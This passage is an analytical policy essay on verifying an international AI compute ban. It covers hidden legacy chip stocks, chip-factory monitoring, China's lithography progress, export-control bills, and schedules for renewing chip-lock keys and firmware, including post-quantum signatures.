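Consumer graphics cards can also train AI models, but far too many people own them for inspectors to keep track of the cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable. Limiting the size of clusters avoids most of this problem. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's 8-bit speed, so someone would need about 48 of them to match 16 H100s.

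A household with one or two gaming cards would be far below that limit. A former cryptocurrency mine with 3,000 cards would match the nominal computing power of 1,000 H100s, although the cards' small memories and slow connections would make it much less effective for training. Its owner should still have to declare them. Shops could report bulk purchases, and inspectors could treat any large collection of gaming cards as an AI cluster. Locks designed for data-centre chips would not affect the cards already in people's homes.

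### How slowly a hidden stock wears out

Some hidden chips will fail every year. If a fraction *f* fails each year and the owner can't replace them, the number left after *t* years is

chips left = chips hidden × (1 − *f*)^*t*.

The table starts with 100,000 hidden H100s.

| Annual loss | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Time for those left after 20 years to reach 10^27 FLOP | Years until only 1,000 are left |
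|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82,000 | 67,000 | 175 days | 228 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 36,000 | 326 days | 90 |
| 9% | 39,000 | 15,000 | 2.1 years | 49 |

The highest rate is close to the one in Meta's Llama 3 training run. Meta blamed 220 interruptions on faulty chips or their memory, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. This probably overstates permanent losses, since a restart or repair can bring some chips back. But the chips were fairly new, so the run is weak evidence of how they would fare after 15 years. Epoch AI calls the lifetime of AI hardware controversial. The 2% and 5% rates are assumptions for chips with lighter use or better care.

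A violator could slow the losses considerably. Chips that run for a few weeks a year are exposed to less heat and wear than chips in constant commercial use, and chips in cool, dry storage should last longer still. Fans, power supplies and cables wear out too, but technicians can take replacements from broken servers or buy many of them legally. A violator that needed only 10,000 working chips could hide 100,000 and treat the rest as spares. Even if it lost 9% of them a year, it would have 10,000 left after 24 years.

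Electricity costs would not stop a determined violator either. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 100,000 H100s all year would cost nearly $100 million, which gives a company a good reason to replace them with more efficient chips. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP would use only about $31,000 of electricity, and one of 10^27 FLOP would use about $31 million, which a government could easily afford.

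A hidden stock therefore shrinks as chips fail, but not fast enough to remove the danger within any period that matters to the ban. For 100,000 chips to fall to 1,000 in 20 years, about 21% would have to fail every year, more than twice the rate implied by Meta's figures. Even then, the remaining chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Waiting helps more if the limit is 10^27 FLOP, because the same 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach it.

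The first failure would probably appear in the first declarations, 120 days into the agreement, as a gap between the number of chips manufacturers had sold and the number members had registered or destroyed. To rule out a hidden stock of 1,000 chips among 20 million, the records would have to be accurate to one chip in 20,000. The smuggling figures suggest that nobody is close to that accuracy, and each year of unrestricted sales before a ban adds millions of chips to trace. A coalition that chooses a limit near 10^24 should assume that someone still has enough legacy chips to break it, and should keep paying for informants and surprise inspections long after those chips have lost their commercial value.

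## Watching for new chip factories outside the regime

Chip locks can enforce a ban only if every factory that makes AI chips installs them. A factory outside the regime could make chips that need no licence and appear in no register. A hidden stock of legacy chips shrinks as chips fail, but a factory can replace the chips that fail and add more every month.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

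A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, a disc usually 300 mm across. The factory prints circuits on the wafer in dozens of layers by lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern onto the silicon. It then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Names such as "28-nanometre" and "7-nanometre" refer to generations of this process. A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors in the same area.

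Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Each machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). ASML also supplies about 90% of immersion machines, the previous generation, which shine deep ultraviolet light (DUV) through a thin layer of water.

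The later steps are nearly as concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants run the process used to make most AI chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the HBM market. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into one unit, and TSMC does much of this packaging too.

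Controls built into chips depend on this concentration of manufacturing because the manufacturer has to build in the lock, load the secret key and record the chip's number. A coalition can supervise those steps in a few plants. If dozens of companies could make AI chips, one of them could leave out the lock and sell to buyers who distrust controlled chips.

### What China makes, and what it plans to make

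China has the only large AI chip industry that is trying to work without Western equipment. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers with several exposures on immersion machines, a technique called multipatterning. TrendForce (2026) puts the limit of a single exposure at about 28 nanometres and says multipatterning can reach 7 but lowers the yield (the share of dies that work). Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The American Enterprise Institute, which argues for tighter controls, cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process.

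Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. It reportedly shipped 800,000 of them in 2025, but the American Enterprise Institute says most of them contained dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. The shipment figure is therefore a poor measure of how many processors Chinese factories can make. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, which would have to come increasingly from China's own plants. In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had about a million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, while the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents in total.

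Memory is currently a tighter limit. CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, has three plants that each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). But no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. OhmyNews reported in *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* that CXMT planned to move 20% of its capacity to HBM during 2026. That would be around 60,000 wafers a month if the 20% applies to all three plants.

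Chinese chip companies have bought foreign high-bandwidth memory through unofficial dealers, usually at several times the normal price. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported in September that the quoted price of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, had risen by 20% to 50% in two months.

China's own lithography has further to go. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion machines. According to Capacity, SMIC had been evaluating one since September 2025, initially for 28-nanometre chips. The manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna, planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang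 khắc* reports that no chipmaker has confirmed using the Chinese machines in production, and that a factory normally needs at least two years to adopt an entirely new model.

China also has a prototype EUV machine, which has produced EUV light but no chips. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but 2030 is widely thought more realistic, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce. Landau Flint, a Chinese company, exhibited a separate EUV light source in Shanghai in autumn 2026. One of its models is rated at just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company's staff expected series production to take three to five years.

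### Other machines and other countries

A few groups are trying to make the light in other ways. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes xLight, an American company that wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and feed it into ASML's machines. A Tsinghua University project has reportedly received money for a test site that would use a different kind of accelerator. Substrate, another American company, is trying to build a complete X-ray lithography machine. Chipmakers would still need ASML if xLight succeeded, but Substrate could become a second supplier. All three projects are at too early a stage to suggest yet that the bottleneck will disappear, but they are a reason to keep watching laboratories.

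Companies are also building new plants outside China. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. In August 2024, it broke ground with European partners on a plant in Dresden for 12- to 28-nanometre chips. The plant is planned to start production by the end of 2027 and to have a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. In India, Tata has announced a plant that would make 50,000 wafers a month using 28-nanometre and older processes. These projects would give the coalition more sites to inspect, but the companies have announced them publicly and buy their equipment from known suppliers.

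### What the draft treaty would monitor

Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft would put AI chip factories under inspection. Monitoring would start when a plant begins making the processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and continue through testing, packaging, sale and installation in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other as long as the treaty's technical body tracked them. Selling equipment, even to another member, would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The difference makes sense because, as Scher and colleagues point out, an AI chip is useful for a few years but a factory can keep producing for many more. They worry that a country could join, build up its factories and then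 leave. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members would normally be refused.

The draft also allows a cap on the world's annual production, so that members can replace old chips without building up a large surplus. Even a modest cap would leave a lot of manufacturing capacity. If the world kept 50 million H100-equivalents and replaced a fifth of them each year, its factories would make about 190,000 a week. A government that seized one week's output could use it to perform 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

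The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28-nanometre process or a newer one. Members couldn't sell such chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members without authorisation, even if the chips had nothing to do with AI. This threshold makes sense for equipment, though it sounds excessive for the chips themselves, since 28-nanometre chips go into cars and household electronics. In congressional testimony, Ball (2025) said that the same immersion machines can make both 28- and 7-nanometre chips. He added that Chinese companies have imported some of these machines for older products and then stockpiled them or moved them to advanced production lines.

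The 28-nanometre line needs better drafting where it applies to chips. The draft treaty classes AI chips as a subset of advanced computer chips, so an AI processor made on a 40-nanometre process might not be covered at all. The commentary on the draft suggests that the treaty is meant to cover any chips that together have enough computing power. The treaty text should state this explicitly and apply the 28-nanometre line only to equipment and ordinary chips.

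### How visible a factory is

Purchases of lithography machines are the best warning of a new factory. Few companies sell the machines, which are large, and each one has a serial number and a service history. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines. Tracking several hundred machines is much easier than tracing 20 million chips.

The records would still have to be nearly perfect, because losing track of one machine could be enough for a small secret production line. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one immersion machine could make at most 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. It says a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps and that the dozen or so finest require two to four exposures each, or roughly 100 passes per wafer. One machine could therefore do the lithography for about 24,000 wafers a year at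 its theoretical limit, or 2,400 at a tenth of that speed.

Tracking the other equipment would give inspectors less warning, since China increasingly makes its own. Local suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Inspectors could follow foreign orders for etching and deposition machines, but a Chinese company could supply them instead without telling anyone abroad.

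Power and water use can reveal a large modern chip factory, which can draw 100 megawatts or more and use millions of litres of very pure water a day. A pilot line would use far less, and it could share an ordinary factory's power, water and waste treatment. Chipmaking chemicals are more distinctive. The AI Futures Project says Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating for wafers) that the country uses in two common kinds of DUV lithography. Unexplained purchases from Japan could therefore be a useful clue until China has good substitutes.

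A factory also needs experienced engineers, who are scarce and may talk. People working on China's EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. But a project can stay secret for a while. According to Soha, China finished the prototype in early 2025 and Reuters revealed it late that year, although TrendForce dates the prototype's assembly to late 2025. Huawei says its newest chips use its own HBM, but hasn't disclosed who makes it or where. Intelligence agencies may know more than the press about both projects, but a treaty organisation shouldn't assume that public information would be enough to detect a new factory.

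The Arizona plant took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and the Dresden plan allows a little over three from the start of construction. Other governments would therefore have years to notice a new commercial factory and respond. They would have much less warning of a concealed line inside an existing 28-nanometre plant, because the building, utilities, staff and lithography machines would already be there. So inspectors should visit plants whose operators say they make only older chips.

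### Illustration: how many wafers a violator needs

Suppose a violator wants 10,000 H100-equivalents and can make chips one-third as fast as an H100. It needs 30,000 working chips. If each wafer holds 60 candidate dies and 30% of them work, a wafer yields 18 chips, so the violator needs about 1,700 wafers. In general,

wafers = H100-equivalents wanted / (relative speed × candidates per wafer × yield).

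The table shows results under different assumptions, always with 60 candidates per wafer. The two rows for older processes assume that manufacturers can now make those chips with few faults. The speed for the 12-nanometre process is that of Nvidia's V100 chip from 2017, and the speed for 28 nanometres is a rough guess based on how many transistors would fit.

| Process and assumptions | Speed compared with an H100 | Yield | Working chips needed | Wafers needed |
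|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, base case | 1/3 | 30% | 30,000 | 1,700 |
| 7 nm, poor yield | 1/3 | 20% | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 7 nm, better yield | 1/3 | 40% | 30,000 | 1,250 |
| 7 nm, two dies in each chip | 1/2 | 30% | 20,000 | 2,200 |
| 12 nm | 1/8 | 80% | 80,000 | 1,700 |
| 28 nm | 1/20 | 80% | 200,000 | 4,200 |

The half-speed row corresponds to the speed that OhmyNews gives for Huawei's Ascend 950. The two dies are an assumption.

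All these quantities are small for a commercial plant. One CXMT plant processes 1,700 wafers in about half a day, although it makes memory and couldn't switch to AI processors without different equipment and a new process. Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies a year is a closer comparison. At 18 working dies per wafer, it would require about 89,000 wafers a year, or 7,400 a month, so the base case of 1,700 wafers is about one week's production.

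Older processes need fewer extra wafers than their chips' lower speed would suggest, because better yields make up for much of the difference. The violator would face larger obstacles after making the wafers. If each 28-nanometre chip used 250 watts, 200,000 of them would need about 100 megawatts with cooling, compared with 14 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. A site that large would be much easier to discover than the factory line that supplied it. The violator would also have to package and connect 20 times as many chips, and find memory for them.

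A violator might not need a secret line. In the base case, it needs only 167 wafers to get 1,000 H100-equivalents, and these fit in seven of the 25-wafer boxes that factories use. The draft treaty cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for monitoring factories. Under that treaty, inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks at chip factories would miss too much, since one person can carry a box of wafers.

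False yield figures would be harder to catch than stolen wafers. If a plant that processes 7,400 wafers a month reported a yield of 30% when the true figure was 31%, it could hide 4,440 working dies a month. Those dies would amount to nearly 1,500 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about eight days. Yields vary by more than one percentage point for ordinary reasons, so the monthly figures could not be used to detect the diversion.

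Diversion of processors would probably be the first failure, and it could start as soon as monitoring did. Inspectors would need to watch the testing machines, count the working dies and see the faulty ones destroyed. They should then compare those counts with the number of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks delivered and finished chips packaged. A diverted processor is of little use for large training runs without HBM, so missing stacks might be the clearest sign. Huawei's unnamed HBM supplier matters because an undeclared source would defeat this comparison.

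### The Match Act

The United States is trying to preserve the bottleneck through export controls. The Match Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would also tighten controls on equipment and services for SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other named companies. The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019 but still permits some sales of older immersion machines.

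American officials would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allies to adopt matching rules. If the allies refused, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign equipment that uses American technology. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that his government was focused on stopping the bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

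In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Match Act to the same annual defence bill as the Chip Security Act. The earlier version would have stopped ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines in China, but by then the leaders had softened it to allow servicing with American permission, Eastland reported. As of November, the White House had commented on the technical details but had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times. None of these rules was yet in force.

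### Do export controls hasten independent supply?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Chinese toolmakers' growing market share since 2021 supports his argument, although state subsidies also helped. While SMIC can buy from ASML, it has little commercial reason to put up with the faults of a new Chinese machine. A ban on those purchases would give it a reason, and toolmakers improve their machines by working with the factories that use them. The Hindustan Times article adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead.

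Supporters of controls reply that imports add to China's capacity now, whereas Chinese substitutes are years away. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. He estimates that with only the machines it already has, China could reach at most about a tenth of American AI chip production through 2035, even if it used them for nothing else. If imports continued at the same rate, it could nearly match American production in ten years.

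The size of the gap favours Brown's side for at least the next few years. Shanghai Aishengna plans to make a total of 25 machines in 2026 and 2027, fewer than China recently imported in four months. Even if it met its 2027 plan and then doubled production every year, it wouldn't make 90 a year until 2030, and its machines may be slower than ASML's. Controls can therefore make China self-sufficient sooner and still leave it with fewer chips for most of the time until then.

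But a ban depends on the absolute number of chips, and at a tenth of American production, China would still have far more chips than it would need to pass 10^24 FLOP. The Match Act might slow the growth of an unmonitored Chinese stock, but it can't prevent a Chinese breakout.

Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. Withdrawing its engineers would reduce China's output, but it would also remove foreigners who see where the machines are and how the factories use them. A coalition should prefer to keep the engineers there and make servicing conditional on inspections. Congress's softer version would allow that.

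### How long the bottleneck could last

Forecasts for Chinese lithography differ partly because they are for different milestones. Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, expect China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but to have no viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese machines will support large-scale commercial chipmaking, which takes longer. Its ranges are 2032 to 2038 for 7-nanometre production with immersion machines and 2037 to 2044 for 5-nanometre production with EUV.

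The AI Futures Project bases those dates on ASML's history. One of its calculations counts 23 years from the start of the main EUV research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre production in 2020, then adds that span to two possible starting dates for China's effort, 2015 and 2021. This is a sensible starting point, but it relies on a single company's experience. China already knows which approach worked, has hired people who helped develop it and has taken parts from older ASML machines, but its suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals have much less experience than ASML's.

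A coalition that excluded China should plan for Chinese immersion machines in large-scale use by about 2032 and EUV machines by about 2037. These dates are the early ends of the ranges, and a safety scheme should use them because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. But the lithography bottleneck has already failed to keep AI chips from China. If Huawei met its target for 2026 and each die were a third as fast as an H100, one year's production would equal about 530,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 22 days, and locks on Nvidia's chips would not slow it.

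The regime would be in a much stronger position if both major powers and the countries that make chipmaking equipment joined. Inspectors would then check China's factories, and a third country would have to build a chip industry without legal access to the machines. If it started with no factories, it might need a decade or more, the time Scher and colleagues allow for rebuilding a dismantled supply chain.

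Under those conditions, the bottleneck for advanced chips could plausibly last 20 years. Article VIII of the draft would help by restricting research on better chip manufacturing, but China would also have to stop its own EUV programme while ASML kept its lead. The estimate is less certain for 28-nanometre chips, because many more companies can make them and used machines are easier to find. It also assumes that no new kind of processor can be made without these factories.

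The main danger would then be a member that left the ban and kept its factories. Cutting off parts and maintenance would reduce its output over the following months, but too late to stop a first batch of 1,700 wafers. A cut-off would also have less effect as the country learned to maintain its own machines. Inspectors should therefore record how long each plant runs its lithography machines without foreign parts or engineers. If a Chinese plant did so for a full year at normal yields, the coalition could no longer rely on a supply cut-off to slow a breakout.

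## Renewing keys, firmware and definitions for each chip generation

A coalition that supervised every chip factory could put a working lock on each new AI chip, but the locks would become less effective over time. Signing keys leak, cryptography weakens and researchers find flaws in firmware. Manufacturers also release processors that negotiators did not foresee when they wrote the rules. A ban lasting decades therefore needs a maintenance schedule, with someone responsible for each task.

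The table gives a plausible renewal schedule. One-week licences suit a compute limit near 10^24 FLOP. The three-month firmware period is an example from Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), and the longer intervals are matters of judgement.

| Interval | Job | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Renew operating licences | Chips drop into a slow mode |
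| 3 months | Issue new firmware or extend the current version | Chips drop into a slow mode |
| 1 year | Replace the keys that sign licences and firmware; review the definition of an AI chip | Stolen keys stay useful; new processors escape the rules |
| 5 years | Audit a new chip design and give it new root keys | Old flaws pass into another generation |
| 10 years | Collect and destroy the oldest chips | Chips with outdated security stay in use |

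### Guarding keys and handing them on

The factory permanently fixes the chip's root of trust, which includes the public key (or a fingerprint of it) that the chip uses to check firmware. Designers can allow some later change by storing several public keys and adding one-time fuses, which are tiny links that a current can break. Breaking a fuse makes the chip reject one of the stored keys, but it can't add a new key.

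Firmware can hold everything else, including the list of who may approve the next update. Aarne and Petrie would give that power to a small group, probably major states or blocs, and load the approvers' public keys during factory assembly. The chip counts each approver's valid signature once and installs an update if there are enough. They suggest requiring fewer signatures for a small change within an agreed range than for new firmware. An update could also change the list of approvers.

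Each approver should keep its private key in a tamper-resistant device in a guarded room. The internet's address system already protects its main signing key this way. Several times a year, trusted people from different countries meet to open safes and activate the device that holds the key. The operators planned to replace that key in October 2017 but postponed the change for a year because many servers didn't seem ready for the new one. A chip licensing scheme would face the same problem, so it would have to send out the new public key signed with the old key, use attestation to confirm that the chips had installed it, and only then retire the old key.

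Replacing keys regularly makes theft much less dangerous. Suppose five governments hold one key each, any three can approve an update, and each key has a 1% chance of theft every year. If nobody replaces the keys, a thief has about a 4.5% chance of holding at least three after 20 years. If the governments replace all five every year, the chance over the same 20 years falls to about 0.02%. Both figures assume the thefts are independent, which may not hold if the governments buy the same model of safe or signing device.

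Approvers can also lose keys. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every approver has to sign a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the life of the current firmware. If each of five keys had a 1% annual chance of loss, the approvers would have a 63% chance of losing at least one within 20 years. After such a loss, they could keep the chips running but could never repair them. It seems better to let four of the five replace a lost key or approve an urgent repair.

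Because a majority of approvers can extend old firmware, some could agree to a stricter version in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

### Why the signatures need replacing

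Petrie's security blocks check licences with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), according to Ansari. Many other devices use ECDSA or an older method called RSA. An attacker has to find the two prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key to forge an RSA signature, or the secret number of steps between two known points on a curve to forge an ECDSA one. Ordinary computers would take far too long to do either.

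In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do both quickly. His method turns each problem into finding the interval at which a sequence of numbers repeats, and a quantum computer can find that interval without working through the sequence. Nobody has yet built a large enough quantum computer. The best quantum attacks known against ordinary shared-key encryption are much weaker, so the chips wouldn't have to change how they encrypt their memory and links.

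On 27 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), its timetable for replacing RSA and ECDSA. NIST will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods after 2030, meaning that organisations may still use them but must accept some risk, and will disallow them after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, points out that deprecation now applies to every approved key size, so using a longer RSA or elliptic-curve key doesn't extend the deadline.

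These deadlines apply to American federal agencies. They don't bind every business, as Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes, and they wouldn't bind a treaty organisation. They are still a reasonable guide to when a cautious designer should stop relying on the old signatures.

The danger for a chip lock is that an attacker could later forge signatures. Expired licences do no harm, but the public key stays in the chip, and an attacker with a quantum computer could use it to calculate the private key. He could then sign any number of new licences, as well as firmware that removes the lock.

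A chip whose fixed code accepts only an ECDSA signature can't recover once a quantum computer can forge that signature. Even if the approvers had already sent out firmware that also required a quantum-resistant signature, the fixed code runs first and would still accept a forgery, so the owner could restart the chip and load his own firmware. After the attack, the chip couldn't distinguish a genuine repair from a forged one, and the coalition would have to replace the chip or guard it.

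Moody and colleagues therefore advised in a 2024 draft that a device should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if its verification code can't be updated and it may still be in use when quantum computers can break current signatures. AI chips could easily meet both conditions. If a design enters production in 2030, sells for five years and each chip lasts ten, the last one retires at the end of 2044.

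The replacement signatures take more space. An ECDSA public key is 64 bytes (Regenscheid 2026). The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature scheme, has a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature. A guarantee processor could easily handle that. It would be harder in Petrie's design, because each of the ten thousand blocks on a chip needs its own key and licence. At one transistor per bit, the public key alone would take up about a quarter of a block's 40,000 transistors. Each renewal would require about 24 megabytes of signatures per chip.

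Other quantum-resistant signatures depend only on hash functions, which produce fingerprints of data. Their public keys can be much smaller, but the signatures are usually larger. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publications list includes new draft versions for keys that sign only a limited number of messages. These versions could suit firmware, which needs few signatures, better than licences, which might need billions.

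ML-DSA is also fairly new, and someone may find a way to break it with an ordinary computer. Designers can guard against this by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics. NIST accepts combinations of old and new methods as a temporary measure, but a chip's fixed code can't be changed later. For a chip that will be used for ten years, combining ML-DSA with a hash-based signature would be better, because the lock would still hold if either were broken.

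Governments may not finish this work on time. NIST says earlier cryptographic changes took 10 to 20 years to go from a new standard to full use. MeriTalk reports that in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the preparations of all 24 major federal agencies it examined. It checked whether they had listed their vulnerable cryptography, estimated the cost of replacing it and tested the new methods. A coalition should therefore put quantum-resistant checks into its first locked chips instead of adding them later.

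### Updating firmware without letting attackers in

Even with perfect cryptography, the firmware will contain mistakes that need fixing. Approvers will also want to update its rules when developers find new ways to train AI. But every update gives attackers a possible way in.

An owner might try to reinstall an old firmware version with a known flaw. The chip can prevent this by storing a version number in protected memory and refusing anything older. The owner might also not install the new version, so Petrie and Aarne would have each licence state the oldest firmware it will work with. They also describe how a state could cheat by delaying an update on some of its chips, perhaps saying they had gone missing in transit, until everyone else has installed it. The state could then break the new rule when nobody else could.

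The length of the licence limits this delay. Suppose the approvers take 30 days to write, check and sign a repair. After they learn of the flaw, a chip could run the flawed version for at most 37 days with one-week licences, or 120 days with 90-day licences. Petrie and Aarne add that if a chip measures its licence by its own clock cycles, the owner can leave the chip idle and save the remaining time. Usage reports would help to expose this.

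Sites without an internet connection can receive updates through a data diode, a link that carries data only one way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions expire after about a month, because engineers will find most mistakes early. Later versions could last longer.

Chips with expired licences run in a slow mode. Petrie and Aarne warn that if such a fallback version has a security flaw, nobody can repair it unless the owner co-operates, because the owner can always choose to stay in that mode. Designers should therefore give it as little code as possible and have outsiders attack it before production starts.

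### Auditing each new design

A new generation of AI chips may have faster links, a different memory layout or several dies in one package, and any of these could let data bypass the guarantee processor. Auditors therefore have to check the chip's connections even if the processor itself hasn't changed.

Aarne and Petrie think that a patient, open review could produce much more secure chips than the usual commercial process, partly because buyers can't easily judge a chip's security. Nvidia has recently released a new architecture about every two years. A ban would ease the pressure to move that fast, and a five-year cycle would leave time for a public audit and a trial production run.

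Rival governments would also need to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, a possible precedent for hiding weaknesses in the design. If designers from rival countries worked together and had to justify every choice, it would be harder for one of them to hide a weakness.

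If the blocs couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this raises the security overhead from 5% to 10%. The increase seems worth accepting for a scheme that has to last decades, because an attacker would need to defeat two independent designs at once.

Inspectors then have to check that the factory makes what the auditors approved. Aarne and Petrie would have a different organisation test every guarantee processor at a randomly chosen site. Representatives of each bloc would watch the production lines. Testers would examine about one finished device in a thousand more closely, feeding it unusual inputs, triggering its tamper response and photographing its circuits. At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 altered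 chips and a 95% chance of discovering a batch of 3,000. Customers would receive random mixtures of chips, so a state that had altered a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

Auditors need to check whether the layout in a scan of a chip matches the published design, which engineers write in a kind of programming language. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) records that participants in the January 2026 workshop also called for ways to verify hardware on a large scale. Until researchers can reliably match scans to designs, auditors have another reason to prefer a small guarantee processor to security blocks spread through the chip. Sampling also can't catch a weakness in the approved design, because chips with that weakness will still match the design.

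### How long a flawed generation stays in use

Suppose the coalition allows factories to make 100,000 AI chips a year, each chip works for ten years, and a new design replaces the old one every five years. About a million chips are in use at any time. The first locked generation goes on sale in January 2030, and its security code has a flaw that a firmware update can't fix.

| When researchers find the flaw | What the factories do | Flawed chips made | When the last one retires |
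|---|---|---|---|
| January 2032 | Stop production at once | 200,000 | End of 2041 |
| January 2032 | Continue until a corrected design is ready two years later | 400,000 | End of 2043 |
| January 2032 | Wait for the next scheduled redesign | 500,000 | End of 2044 |
| January 2037, after designers have copied the flaw into the next generation | Stop production at once | 700,000 | End of 2046 |

Even if the factories stop production immediately, flawed chips stay in use for almost ten more years. If each were as fast as an H100, 200,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. Replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $6 billion, and replacing 700,000 would cost $21 billion.

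A shorter redesign cycle would reduce the number of flawed chips but give auditors less time. Reusing a well-tested security circuit would save work, but one flaw could then affect two or more generations, as in the last row. Two guarantee processors from different designers would reduce that risk.

The separate security devices that Baker and colleagues propose would make a recall much cheaper. At a hypothetical $1,000 per device, replacing them in 200,000 machines would cost $200 million. To discourage owners from disconnecting the device, the machine should be unable to run at full speed without it. This limit would again depend on code in the AI chip, but the code could be much simpler than a full lock.

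The coalition should also set aside money for a recall in advance. If it waited until researchers found a flaw, governments would argue about the cost while the flawed chips kept running.

### What counts as an AI chip

All this maintenance applies only to chips that the law covers, and a company can escape it by selling a processor that falls just outside the definition. The American export controls of October 2022, for example, covered chips that combined high speed with links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which was essentially an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second.

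In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed test. The new measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. The rule also uses performance per square millimetre, so that companies can't avoid it by selling many small chips.

Aarne and Petrie slightly overstate how well this update covered the relevant chips. They consider it successful because smuggling replaced legal ways around the rules, but Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the rule's lower limits. The H20 was much slower at computing than an H100 but had more memory, which made it good at running existing models. The US government didn't require a licence for it until April 2025.

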